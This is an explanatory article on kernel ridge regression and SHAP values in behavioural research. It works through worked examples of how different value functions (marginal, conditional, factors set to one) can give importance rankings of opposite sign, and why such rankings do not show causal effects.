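# Interpreting kernel regression with SHAP values in behavioural research

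## Kernel regression, Shapley values and the importance ranking

Kernel regression is a family of statistical methods that predict a person's outcome from the outcomes of similar people. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) splits a model's prediction into one contribution per predictor, which is any input variable, such as a questionnaire score. Behavioural researchers use the two together when they expect curved relations or interactions that an ordinary linear regression would miss, but still want to report which variables matter most. They usually publish a ranking of the predictors by the average size of their contributions.

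In a typical study, researchers give several hundred students questionnaires that yield about thirty scale scores, including anxiety, loneliness, sleep quality and family support. Most of these scores correlate with one another. The outcome is a further score, life satisfaction. The researchers fit a kernel regression to most of the sample, check its predictions on the remaining students, compute SHAP values and present them in a bar chart with the longest bar at the top. If that bar is for loneliness, readers may conclude, without sufficient evidence, that loneliness lowers students' life satisfaction more than anything else does, and that a university wanting happier students should start there.

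Published papers often encourage this reading. *A study on the factors influencing university students' subjective well-being* compared six models on survey data from China. The most accurate was a support vector machine, a relative of kernel regression that sorts people into classes. Depression, interpersonal sensitivity and hostility topped its Shapley ranking, and the paper describes psychological risk factors and family functioning as "important influencing factors". In *Students' stress prediction and explainable analysis based on improved decision trees*, one sentence begins with the impact of blood pressure on the model's prediction and ends by calling blood pressure "a key factor affecting students' stress levels". Other researchers are more careful. *Associations between perceived stress, sleep quality, and suicidal ideation* presents its SHAP analysis as evidence on predictive contribution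 and rules out causal inference from it. To judge between these readings, one has to know how the ranking is computed, starting with the model.

### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression, the main form of kernel regression here, needs a rule that turns two people's answers into a similarity. The usual choice is the Gaussian function:

k(x, x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ² )

x and x′ are the predictor values of two people, and ‖x − x′‖² is the sum of their squared differences over all predictors. Researchers normally put the predictors on a common scale first. The bandwidth ℓ sets how fast similarity falls as answers differ. Similarity is 1 for two people with identical answers, about 0.61 at a distance of one bandwidth, and about 0.01 at three bandwidths.

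The prediction for a new person x is a weighted sum of that person's similarities to the n people in the training data:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The weights αᵢ come from a trade-off. The method looks for the function that makes the squared errors on the training data small, while a penalty λ charges it for being rough. As Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *RKHS-SHAP*, explain, a result called the representer theorem guarantees that the best function has the form of the sum above. The weights then have an exact solution:

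α = (K + λI)⁻¹ y

K is the matrix of similarities between all pairs of people in the training set, I is the identity matrix, and y holds their outcomes, conveniently measured as deviations from the sample mean.

In an example with two training people, Anna's outcome is 4 points above the mean and Ben's is 2 points below it. Their similarity is 0.5, and λ is 0.5. The formula gives Anna a weight of 3.5 and Ben a weight of −2.5. For a new person with a similarity of 0.8 to Anna and 0.4 to Ben, the model predicts an outcome 0.8 × 3.5 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.8 points above the mean. It predicts 2.25 points above the mean for Anna, rather than her actual 4, because the penalty pulls every prediction towards the mean.

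With no penalty, the function would reproduce every training outcome exactly, including measurement error, while a very large penalty would make it predict the mean for everyone. If the bandwidth is very small, each person counts as similar only to themselves, so the model is of little use for predicting new people's outcomes. If it is very large, everyone counts as similar to everyone else, and the function can curve only slightly.

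Researchers choose the penalty and the kernel's width by cross-validation. They hide part of the data, fit the model to the rest under many combinations of settings, and keep the combination that best predicts the hidden part. Vidaurre, Llera and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioural relevance of spontaneous, transient brain network interactions in fMRI*, used kernel ridge regression to predict traits such as intelligence and personality from brain scans of 1,003 people. They divided the sample into ten parts without splitting families, and chose both settings in a nested loop, so that the data used to test a prediction were not used to choose its settings.

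A reader used to linear regression will look for a coefficient per predictor and find none. The model has one weight per person. A predictor enters only through the distance, pooled with all the others, and its slope at any point is

∂f/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) (xᵢⱼ − xⱼ) / ℓ²

which changes with the person's value on every other predictor. Vidaurre and colleagues mention the same drawback in their own setting, where one coefficient per subject replaced one per brain area and left it unclear which areas had driven the predictions.

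An older workaround gives each predictor its own bandwidth and treats a large bandwidth as a sign of little relevance. Chau and colleagues object that these bandwidths describe only the model as a whole, not individual predictions. They add that the bandwidths depend on the grid of settings the researcher tried, and that a bandwidth for a yes/no variable is hard to compare with one for a continuous score.

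Two related methods share the problem. Support vector regression uses the same kind of weighted sum but ignores errors below a set tolerance, so many people in the training data get a weight of zero. Gaussian process regression starts from a probability distribution over possible functions and updates it with the data. Its mean prediction follows the kernel ridge formula, with the noise variance in place of λ, and it also gives a measure of uncertainty. *Assessment of PTSD in military personnel via machine learning* used the classification version, described it as "akin to a black box machine" and applied SHAP for that reason.

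### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work. Let v(S) be what a group S of players can earn together, and let there be M players in all. Player j's share is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain j, the empty group included. The right-hand bracket is what j adds on joining S. The left-hand bracket is a weight, and an easy way to understand it is to imagine the players entering a room one by one in random order. It is the probability that exactly the members of S are already inside when j arrives. A player's share is therefore the average of what they add on arrival, taken over all possible orders.

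This rule is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies all four axioms listed in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019).

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to everything the full group gains | φ₁ + … + φ_M = v(all) − v(∅) |
| Symmetry | Two players who add the same to every group get the same share | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ |
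| Dummy player | A player who never adds anything gets nothing | If v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S) for every S, then φⱼ = 0 |
| Linearity | The shares in two combined games are the sums of the shares in each, and scaling a game scales its shares | φⱼ(v + w) = φⱼ(v) + φⱼ(w); φⱼ(av) = aφⱼ(v) |

Earlier researchers had already carried the idea over to predictive models when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave it the name SHAP. The predictors become the players and one person's prediction becomes the total. The worth of a group, v(S), is the model's expected prediction for someone about whom one knows only the predictors in S; researchers disagree on how to treat the rest as unknown. When one knows nothing, the expected prediction is the average over the sample, and this average is the baseline φ₀. The efficiency axiom then gives

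f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M

so that one person's SHAP values always add up to the gap between that person's prediction and the baseline.

Suppose a model predicts a depression score from stress, poor sleep and social support. Its average prediction is 10, and its prediction for one student is 15. Learning the student's stress score raises the expected prediction by 4 points if sleep is unknown and by 3 if sleep is known, because the two overlap. Poor sleep adds 3 points when it comes before stress and 2 when it comes after. The student's good social support subtracts 1 point regardless of order. Stress precedes sleep in half of the possible orders, so averaging over them gives SHAP values of 3.5 for stress, 2.5 for poor sleep and −1 for support. These sum to 5, the difference between 10 and 15. The calculation splits the overlapping point equally between stress and sleep because its rule is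 symmetric, and it uses no information about whether stress disturbs sleep or bad sleep causes stress.

In a linear model with independent predictors the formula shrinks to something one can check by hand. If f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_M x_M, Aas and colleagues show that

φⱼ = βⱼ (xⱼ − meanⱼ)

with a baseline equal to the prediction for a person who is average on everything. The sign of a SHAP value is thus the product of two signs. One belongs to the slope, and the other depends on whether the person stands above or below the mean. Suppose each point of social support lowers the predicted depression score by 0.5, and the average support score is 20. A student who scores 14 gets a SHAP value of +3 for support, and a student who scores 26 gets −3. A positive value for support does not mean that support raises depression in the model. It means here that this student has less of it than most.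 Kernel regression has no single βⱼ, but the caution carries over, since every SHAP value measures a departure from the baseline.

### From one person to a ranking

To get from single predictions to a ranking, researchers compute SHAP values for many people and average their absolute sizes:

importance of predictor j = (1/n) Σᵢ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) formally defines this quantity and describes how scientists use it to sort predictors, select some of them and interpret the result, although SHAP was originally designed for single predictions. Without the absolute value, positive and negative contributions would cancel, and in the linear model above they would average to exactly zero for every predictor.

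In a linear model, the length of a predictor's bar, its average absolute SHAP value, is the size of the slope multiplied by the predictor's mean distance from its own average. A steep slope can therefore produce a short bar if people in the sample hardly differ on that predictor. For example, age will rank low in a survey of first-year students, however large its effect over a lifetime.

The bars are in the units of the model's output. *Predicting Depressive Symptoms From Cross‐Sectional and Longitudinal Data*, which used boosted decision trees, reports values of 1.681 for neuroticism, 0.957 for academic stress and 0.908 for subjective support. Neuroticism moved the predicted symptom score by an average of about 1.7 points, up for some people and down for others. These values are not percentages of explained variance, and a bar twice as long does not mean that an intervention would have twice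 the effect.

Bar charts don't show direction, so most papers add a beeswarm plot, which has one row per predictor and one dot per person in each row. A dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the person scored high or low on the predictor. If the dots for high scorers cluster on the right, high scores go with higher predictions. In the same study of depressive symptoms, high scores on most predictors raised predictions, while high subjective support tended to lower them. A long thin tail in a row indicates that the predictor matters for only a few people, which an average doesn't show. For unordered categories such as region, the colours are only codes, according to a caption in *Machine-Learning Prediction of Health-Related Quality of Life*.

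A dependence plot shows one predictor, with each person's score on the horizontal axis and their SHAP value on the vertical. For the linear model, the dots form a straight line that crosses zero at the mean. A kernel regression usually produces a curved band. If people with the same score have different SHAP values, the contribution of that score also depends on their other answers. The quality-of-life study advises treating patterns in the band as exploratory, so a bend should not be read as a threshold, such as a number of hours of sleep below which mood drops sharply.

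The importance ranking also depends on whose predictions are averaged. In *Evaluating clinical and neuroimaging predictors for cognitive-behavioral therapy outcome in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, the researchers computed SHAP values only for patients each model had not seen in training, and pooled them across the rounds of cross-validation. This keeps the ranking from describing predictions the model had partly memorised. Using unseen patients does not help if the model predicts badly. Models that predict age or cognition from brain scans often have moderate to low accuracy, and *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box* strongly discourages interpreting their individual predictions in isolation. The paper uses SHAP values only to extract patterns across many people.

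### What "importance" can mean

"Importance" on a SHAP chart can mean how much the fitted model uses a predictor, how much the predictor helps anyone forecast the outcome, or how much the outcome would change if someone altered the predictor.

Model reliance is the degree to which a fitted model's predictions depend on a predictor. The term comes from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, who chose it over "importance" to make clear that they were describing prediction models. They measure it by dividing the model's expected error after scrambling the predictor across people by its ordinary error. A ratio of 2 means that the error doubles, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance. Computing this ratio requires the true outcomes, whereas a SHAP ranking requires only the predictors and the prediction function, as Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) point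 out in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. One could therefore compute a SHAP ranking even for a model that predicts no better than chance.

A SHAP ranking shows which predictors one model relies on, and another model of the same data may rely on different ones. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Sleep Quality in Patients with Multiple Sclerosis* gives SHAP rankings for three models of the same sleep-quality score. Severity of restless legs ranked first in all three. Depression was among the top five predictors in a random forest and the top three in boosted trees, but not among the top four in support vector regression.

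Predictive importance is the degree to which a predictor improves predictions of new outcomes. This definition is ambiguous because a predictor may be informative alone or informative given the others. Ewald and colleagues show with small examples that neither implies the other. If an outcome occurs exactly when one of two independent coin flips comes up heads and the other tails, neither flip is informative alone, but together they predict the outcome perfectly. Conversely, a noisy copy of a good predictor is informative alone but adds nothing once the original is in the model. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for importance measures, calls the contribution beyond the other predictors "incremental" and notes that it is much harder to estimate than a plain association.

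A kernel regression can rely on a predictor that has no incremental value. If a researcher enters the same stress questionnaire twice with a common bandwidth, both copies affect the distance in the same way, so they get equal SHAP values for every student and equal bars in the chart. Yet dropping either copy loses no information. Ewald and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a model predicts an outcome as x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and neither is related to the outcome. The prediction is zero for every real person, but scrambling x₁ triples the expected squared error, and the linear SHAP formula gives both predictors sizeable values that cancel.

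A causal effect is the change in the outcome that would result from intervening on the predictor, which is what the university in the opening example needs to know. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated consumer behaviour so that the true effects were known. They generated 10,000 customers who either renewed a subscription or let it lapse, and fitted boosted trees to eight predictors. Customers' need for the product affected both renewal and several of the predictors, but the model had no measure of it. Discounts, advertising spend and the number of bugs a customer reported were the top three predictors in the SHAP ranking. The equations used in the simulation determine how important each of them was in the other two senses.

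| Predictor | Place in the SHAP ranking | Information beyond the other predictors | Effect of changing it on renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising spend | Top three | None, given product usage and time since the last upgrade | None |
| Bugs reported | Top three | Some, as a sign of how much the customer needs the product | None |
| Discount | Top three | Some, because sales staff offer more to customers with less need | A small increase |

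Advertising spend ranked high because the model was biased towards simple solutions and this one variable summarised several real causes. The model also predicted fewer renewals at higher discounts, although a larger discount made any given customer slightly more likely to stay, so for a manager even the direction of the effect was wrong. The same model would have forecast next year's revenue well. It also got one causal effect right, that of the regional economy, which in the simulation was independent of the other predictors and of the customers' unmeasured need.

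## How SHAP values are computed for a kernel regression

A kernel regression cannot make a prediction for a student whose loneliness score is missing, because it uses all the predictors to calculate the student's distance from the training data. The Shapley formula, however, needs a prediction for every group S of predictors, with the predictors outside S treated as unknown. Researchers supply these predictions with a value function, a rule that assigns a prediction v(S) to each group. They also have to deal with the number of groups, which is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, for thirty questionnaire scales. Methods differ in how they handle these two problems, and two methods can give the same predictor SHAP values of opposite sign for the same model and person.

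### Filling in unknown predictors

Marginal SHAP keeps the scores one knows and fills in the rest from other people in the sample:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_S̄) ]

Here x_S stands for the student's scores on the known predictors, and X_S̄ for a randomly chosen person's scores on the unknown ones. Researchers estimate this average from background data, a set of B people z₁, …, z_B:

v(S) ≈ (1/B) Σ_b f(x_S, z_b,S̄)

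Every term is the prediction for a hybrid person, who has the student's answers on some scales and person b's answers on the others. Person b's answers stay together, so the hybrids preserve the correlations among the unknown predictors, but they ignore correlations between the unknown predictors and the known ones. For example, if the student is very lonely, the method still fills in family support from everybody, including people who are rarely lonely.

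Conditional SHAP fills in the unknown predictors only from people who share the known scores:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose a model has two inputs, stress and sleep problems, but predicts depression from stress alone, at 2 points per standard deviation. The inputs are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.6, and a student scores one standard deviation above the mean on both. Marginal SHAP gives stress +2 and sleep problems 0, because changing the sleep score never changes the prediction. Under conditional SHAP, knowing only the sleep score raises the expected stress score by 0.6 standard deviations, and so raises the expected prediction by 1.2 points. If the stress score is already known, the sleep score adds nothing. Sleep problems therefore get the average of these two contributions, (1.2 + 0)/2 = +0.6, and stress gets the remaining +1.4.

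Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the conditional and marginal value functions generally agree only when the predictors are independent. Questionnaire scales are rarely independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation, but proposed assuming independent predictors to simplify the calculation, which turns the conditional formula into the marginal one. Researchers still disagree about which value function is right.

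Conditional SHAP is also harder to compute. Hardly any two students have the same scores on ten scales, so the researcher can seldom average over matching students and has to model how the unknown scores depend on the known ones. Aas and colleagues know of no explicit formula for a non-linear model with dependent predictors. One of their solutions is to fit a multivariate normal distribution to the predictors and draw the unknown scores from it, given the known ones. Chau and colleagues object that these draws take a lot of computation, because each student's known scores require new draws. *shapr* (2025) describes software for conditional Shapley values in R and Python.

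### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values for any model by running a regression on groups of predictors. Despite its name, it has no special connection with kernel regression. Its kernel is a set of weights for the groups, and these weights are the same for every type of model, whereas the kernel in kernel regression is the similarity function.

The method approximates v(S) by a sum with one term for each known predictor. It looks for the coefficients that minimise

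Σ_S w(S) [ φ₀ + Σ_{j∈S} φⱼ − v(S) ]²

with the weights

w(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

M is the number of predictors, s is the number of predictors in S, and C(M, s) is the number of groups of that size. For the empty group and the full group, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the sum must match v(S) exactly for both. φ₀ must therefore equal the baseline, and the other coefficients must add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

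The earlier example of a depression score, with SHAP values of 3.5 for stress, 2.5 for poor sleep and −1 for social support, illustrates the regression. With three predictors, each of the six groups other than the empty and full ones has a weight of 1/3.

| Known predictors | Expected prediction v(S) | Baseline plus SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Stress | 14 | 13.5 |
| Poor sleep | 13 | 12.5 |
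| Support | 9 | 9 |
| Stress, poor sleep | 16 | 16 |
| Stress, support | 13 | 12.5 |
| Poor sleep, support | 12 | 11.5 |
| All three | 15 | 15 |

The sum is off by half a point for four of the groups because stress and poor sleep share one point of information, which a sum of separate terms cannot represent. Any other coefficients that meet the two constraints give a larger squared error.

A table for thirty predictors would have over a billion rows, so KernelSHAP evaluates a sample of them. As Covert and Lee (2020) describe in *Improving KernelSHAP*, the software draws groups with probabilities proportional to w(S) and fits the constrained regression to the draws. Very small and very large groups have the highest weights, and with thirty predictors, about 26% of the draws contain exactly one known or exactly one unknown predictor. Covert and Lee recommend pairing every sampled group with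 its complement, the group of all predictors left out of it, which makes the estimates less variable for the same amount of computing. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes that sampling groups is efficient because each one helps to estimate the SHAP values of all predictors at once.

According to the SHAP package's documentation, its KernelSHAP function simulates a missing predictor by replacing its value with values from the background data. A researcher who keeps the default therefore gets marginal SHAP values. For M predictors, the function samples 2M + 2048 groups of predictors by default, which is 2,108 groups for thirty predictors. It runs the model on every background person for each group, so with 100 background people it needs about 210,000 predictions to explain one student. The default covers every group when there are eleven predictors or fewer. With more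 predictors, the SHAP values contain some sampling error.

Another default matters more for a ranking of thirty scales. Since version 0.47.0, the package has selected ten predictors for each prediction before estimating their SHAP values, and the other twenty get zero for that student. A predictor may therefore have a short bar because it often narrowly missed selection. The selection can also break the symmetry axiom, because eleven predictors with identical roles cannot all get the same nonzero value if only ten are selected. Researchers who want a value estimated for every scale have to change this setting.

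### Averaging similarities

The Gaussian similarity function has a property that KernelSHAP does not use. Because it is the exponential of a sum over predictors, it splits into a product with one factor per predictor:

k(x, x′) = Π_j kⱼ(xⱼ, x′ⱼ), with kⱼ(xⱼ, x′ⱼ) = exp( −(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / 2ℓ² )

A factor of 1 means two people have the same score on predictor j, and a factor near 0 means their scores are far apart. Statisticians call a similarity function of this form a product kernel. The linear kernel, which adds the products of two people's scores, is not a product kernel.

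Chau and colleagues' method, RKHS-SHAP, takes its name from the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions in which a kernel regression looks for its solution. With a product kernel, the marginal value function becomes

v(S) = Σᵢ αᵢ k_S(x, xᵢ) · [ (1/B) Σ_b k_S̄(z_b, xᵢ) ]

The factor k_S is the student's similarity to training person i on the known predictors. The bracket is the average similarity of the background people to the same training person on the unknown predictors. The method therefore multiplies similarities that the researcher can compute in advance, instead of building hybrid people and running the model on them. In a simulation with two predictors, Chau and colleagues found that RKHS-SHAP and KernelSHAP recovered the true marginal SHAP values with identical accuracy, but RKHS-SHAP was much faster.

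For conditional SHAP, the method replaces the equal weights 1/B with weights that favour people who resemble the student on the known predictors. If the n people in the training data serve as background, the weights are

w = (K_S + nηI)⁻¹ k_S

where K_S holds the training people's similarities to one another on the known predictors, and k_S holds their similarities to the student. This is the formula of kernel ridge regression again, with a new penalty η. In effect, the method runs a second kernel regression for every group, to predict from the known scores how similar the student would be to each training person on the unknown ones. The researcher does not have to assume a normal distribution. The estimates do depend on η, however, and on whether the relation between known and unknown predictors is smooth enough for a kernel regression to learn.

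RKHS-SHAP is simplest with a product kernel, but Chau and colleagues extended it to other kernels. They also proved that two people with nearly the same answers get nearly the same SHAP values if the fitted function is not too rough. Their method changes only how v(S) is computed. It still uses the regression from KernelSHAP to turn these values into SHAP values, and it still has to sample the groups of predictors when there are many predictors.

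### Exact values for product kernels

Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, removed the need for sampling by choosing a different value function. Their method, PKeX-Shapley, handles an unknown predictor by setting its similarity factor to 1:

v(S) = Σᵢ αᵢ Π_{j∈S} kⱼ(xⱼ, xᵢⱼ)

The method treats the student as identical to every person in the training data on every unknown predictor. It needs no background data and no assumption about how the predictors are distributed.

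Under this rule, learning the score on predictor j multiplies the term for training person i by the factor kᵢⱼ. The term therefore changes by (kᵢⱼ − 1) times the product of the factors already known. The Shapley formula gives all groups of the same size the same weight, so the method needs only the sum of these products for each size. With three other predictors whose factors are a, b and c, the sums are 1 for the empty group, a + b + c for groups of one, ab + ac + bc for groups of two, and abc for the group of three. Writing e_q for the sum over groups of size q, and μ(q) for the Shapley weight of each such group, one gets

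φⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢ (kᵢⱼ − 1) Σ_q μ(q) e_q

where q runs from 0 to M − 1 and the sums e_q leave out predictor j. A recursion builds these sums one predictor at a time and reuses them across predictors. The computing time for all M SHAP values grows in proportion to M²n, which computer scientists write as O(M²n). For thirty predictors and 500 training people, M²n is 450,000. In tests with fifty predictors, PKeX-Shapley took about two seconds per person, and methods that sampled 500 groups took about thirty.

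The algorithm requires a product kernel. Mohammadi and colleagues regard this as largely unavoidable, because fast exact computation needs some structure to exploit. A Gaussian kernel qualifies, whether the predictors share one bandwidth or have separate ones. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses a similar recursion for a type of Gaussian process regression. Its algorithm returns a mean and a variance for each SHAP value, so a researcher can report how uncertain each value is under the model.

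Exact computation no longer depends on setting factors to 1. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, compute marginal SHAP for product kernels without sampling groups. Their method rests on an identity that holds for each pair of a training person and a background person. Let kⱼ be the student's similarity factor with the training person on predictor j, and let k̃ⱼ be the background person's. The pair's contribution to φⱼ, before weighting by αᵢ/B, is

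(kⱼ − k̃ⱼ) ∫₀¹ Π_{l≠j} [ (1 − t) k̃_l + t k_l ] dt

One can think of t as the probability that each of the other predictors is known. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 reproduces the Shapley weights. With M predictors, the integrand is a polynomial in t of degree at most M − 1, so a standard integration rule gives the exact answer from M/2 evaluation points, or fifteen for thirty scales. The SHAP values are exact only for the chosen background data and would change with a different set of background people.

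### One prediction, two signs

A model trained on two people is small enough to work through by hand. One person scores 0 on both predictors and has an outcome of 1.371. The other scores 1 on both and has an outcome of 2.335. The similarity function is k = exp(−squared distance), which corresponds to a bandwidth of about 0.71, and the penalty λ is 0.1. The outcomes are raw scores, not deviations from the mean.

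The squared distance between the two people is 2, so their similarity is e⁻² = 0.135. The weights have to satisfy

1.1 α₁ + 0.135 α₂ = 1.371

0.135 α₁ + 1.1 α₂ = 2.335

and the solution is α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 2. For someone who scores 1 on both predictors, the model predicts 1 × 0.135 + 2 × 1 = 2.135. For someone who scores 0 on both, it predicts 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.135 = 1.271.

Now take the prediction of 2.135, with the two training people as background. The baseline for marginal SHAP is the average of the two predictions, 1.703. If one knows only that the first predictor is 1, the second comes from the background and is either 0 or 1. The model predicts 1.104 at (1, 0) and 2.135 at (1, 1), which makes an average of 1.619. The second predictor gives the same figure, since the two play identical roles. Each predictor's SHAP value is therefore

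½ [ (1.619 − 1.703) + (2.135 − 1.619) ] = +0.216

When PKeX-Shapley sets both factors to 1, the baseline is the sum of the weights, 1 + 2 = 3. With one predictor known, the first training person's factor on it is e⁻¹ = 0.368 and the second's is 1, so v(S) = 1 × 0.368 + 2 × 1 = 2.368. Each predictor now gets

½ [ (2.368 − 3) + (2.135 − 2.368) ] = −0.432

| | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Factors set to 1 |
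|---|---|---|---|
| Neither predictor known | 1.703 | 1.703 | 3 |
| One predictor known | 1.619 | 2.135 | 2.368 |
| Both known | 2.135 | 2.135 | 2.135 |
| SHAP value of each predictor | +0.216 | +0.216 | −0.432 |

Both columns use the same model and person, and all the calculations are exact. The sign differs because the two methods compare the prediction with different baselines. Marginal SHAP explains why this person's prediction is higher than the average prediction in the sample. With factors set to 1, the SHAP values explain why the prediction is lower than it would be for someone who resembled both training people perfectly. No such person can exist, because nobody can score both 0 and 1 on the same predictor. Mohammadi and colleagues note in *QuadraSHAP* that, in general, setting factors to 1 need not correspond to any reference person.

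The negative sign also follows from the formula. A Gaussian factor is at most 1, so learning a score cannot increase a person's similarity to the training data. When all the weights are positive, as they are here, no SHAP value can be positive. The person who scores 0 on both predictors gets −0.865 for each, compared with −0.216 under marginal SHAP. A beeswarm plot of the −0.432 and −0.865 values would have every dot to the left of zero, even though high scores on both predictors go with higher predictions.

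The contrast is partly due to the raw outcomes. If the researcher subtracts their mean before fitting the model, the weights become −0.5 and +0.5, their sum is zero, and both methods give each predictor +0.216. But subtracting the mean does not make the methods agree for every dataset. Suppose two people give identical answers and have outcomes 1 point above the mean, and a third, with almost no similarity to them, has an outcome 2 points below. With λ = 0.1, the weights sum to −0.87, while the average prediction is 0.03. For a new person with a prediction of −0.5, the SHAP values would add up to +0.37 if the baseline is the sum of the weights and −0.53 if it is the average prediction.

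These differences affect how to interpret published comparisons of methods. In *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models*, Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath (2023) developed an earlier exact method, SVERAD, for Gaussian kernels with yes/no predictors. SVERAD also drops the factors of unknown predictors, but it sets v(S) to 0 when nothing is known. In the two-person example, this third baseline would give each predictor +1.068. The researchers compared SVERAD with KernelSHAP on a support vector machine that classified chemical compounds with 93% accuracy. The median correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.12, and they concluded that KernelSHAP had a limited ability to approximate the exact values.

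The low correlation does not establish this, because KernelSHAP filled in unknown predictors from 100 training compounds. It was therefore estimating a different quantity from SVERAD, and the two would have disagreed even if KernelSHAP had evaluated every group. For a random forest in the same study, KernelSHAP's values had a correlation of 0.994 with those from TreeSHAP, an exact method for decision trees that also fills in unknown predictors from background data. Sampling error may still explain part of the gap for the support vector machine, which had 5,487 predictors. On Gaussian-kernel models with 5,000 predictors, QuadraSHAP's developers found that KernelSHAP's typical errors were between 10% and 43% of the largest SHAP value when it sampled 1,000 groups.

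In *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, Lamens and Bajorath (2025) repeated the comparison on ten sets of compounds and again found little agreement. They recommend checking any explanation with an alternative method. For a kernel regression, this check helps assess computational error only if both methods use the same value function.

### Predictions for people who do not exist

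In the two-person example, marginal SHAP used the model's prediction at (1, 0). If every person in the population has equal scores on the two predictors, this point is off-support, meaning that no one has that combination of scores. The model predicts 1.104 there, which is lower than its prediction for either person in the training data.

The prediction at (1, 0) is low because neither training person is close to that point, and it is not evidence that such people would have low outcomes. The squared distance to each training person is 1, so each similarity is 0.368 and the prediction is 0.368 × (1 + 2) = 1.104. A Gaussian kernel regression adds up weighted similarities, so its predictions approach zero in every direction away from the training data. At (3, 0) the prediction is only 0.014. A linear regression would continue along its slope, which may be just as wrong. If the researcher has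 centred the outcomes, zero is the sample mean, so the model predicts an average outcome for people unlike anyone in the data.

This behaviour affects the SHAP values through the groups in which only some predictors are known. In the example, learning that the first predictor is 1 lowers the expected prediction from 1.703 to 1.619, even though everyone in the data who scores 1 on it has the higher prediction. Learning the second score then raises the prediction by 0.516. Under conditional SHAP, whichever score is learned first raises the prediction by 0.432, and the other adds nothing. Each predictor's average contribution is the same under both methods because the two predictors have identical roles. If the predictors had unequal influence, the SHAP values would usually differ between the methods.

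A survey with thirty correlated scales produces many such hybrids. For example, a hybrid might combine one student's extreme loneliness and poor sleep with another's large circle of friends and low anxiety. Squared differences add up over all predictors, so a hybrid can be far from every real student even if each of its scores is common. A small bandwidth makes the problem worse.

The marginal form of RKHS-SHAP has the same problem, since averaging similarities gives the same v(S) as averaging predictions for hybrids. Conditional SHAP avoids it in principle, but only if the researcher has modelled the dependence between predictors well. Chau and colleagues cite evidence that some methods for conditional SHAP also generate hypothetical people outside the observed data. Setting factors to 1 creates no hybrids, but the resulting partial sums are not predictions for real people either.

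Researchers can check how much marginal SHAP depends on off-support points by computing each hybrid's similarity to the closest person in the training data. In the example, that similarity is 1 for both real people and 0.368 for the hybrid at (1, 0).

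## The view that a ranking shows what drives behaviour

Behavioural researchers usually compute SHAP values for a fitted model because they want to learn about people, and some think the ranking of predictors helps them do so. They reason that if a model accurately predicts the life satisfaction of students outside the training data, it has captured patterns that hold beyond the people it was fitted to. SHAP values show which predictors the model uses to make those predictions, so the ranking should be evidence about life satisfaction itself, and perhaps about what would raise it.

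### The argument from prediction

A kernel regression can fit curves and interactions, so its ranking may miss less than a linear model's. If lack of sleep affects mood only below five hours a night, a straight line fitted to all students will understate the effect for those who sleep least, and sleep may rank near the bottom. Flexible models can also handle many predictors at once. *Identifying the top predictors of student well-being across cultures* (2024) describes machine learning as a way to enter, for example, 100 predictors and see which predict best, whereas conventional analyses usually start from a small theoretical model. A ranking might therefore draw attention to a variable that no theory had included.

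The argument depends most on the test with new data. Rocca and Yarkoni (2021), in *Putting Psychology to the Test*, illustrated the value of this test with data from the Many Labs project, in which researchers at many sites repeated 13 well-known psychology experiments. In one experiment, people estimated the height of Mount Everest after seeing a number that was far too high or far too low. The number they saw explained 57% of the variance in the estimates, both for the people used to fit the model and for those left out. In another, people said how likely they would be to attend a football game on a freezing day if they had paid for the ticket or got it free. The effect of paying was statistically significant, but for people left out of the fitting, the model predicted slightly worse than the mean did (R² = −0.02). The effect was also significant at 15 of the 36 individual sites, but at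 14 of these the model failed to predict new people's answers.

Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, had already argued that psychology's focus on causal explanation had produced intricate theories with little or unknown ability to predict behaviour. They added that behaviour may be too complicated to capture in any model that people can understand. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017) made a similar case for the social sciences and also called for research on how predictable social systems are in principle. Without knowing that limit, it is hard to tell whether a model that explains 10% of the variance is poor or close to the best possible.

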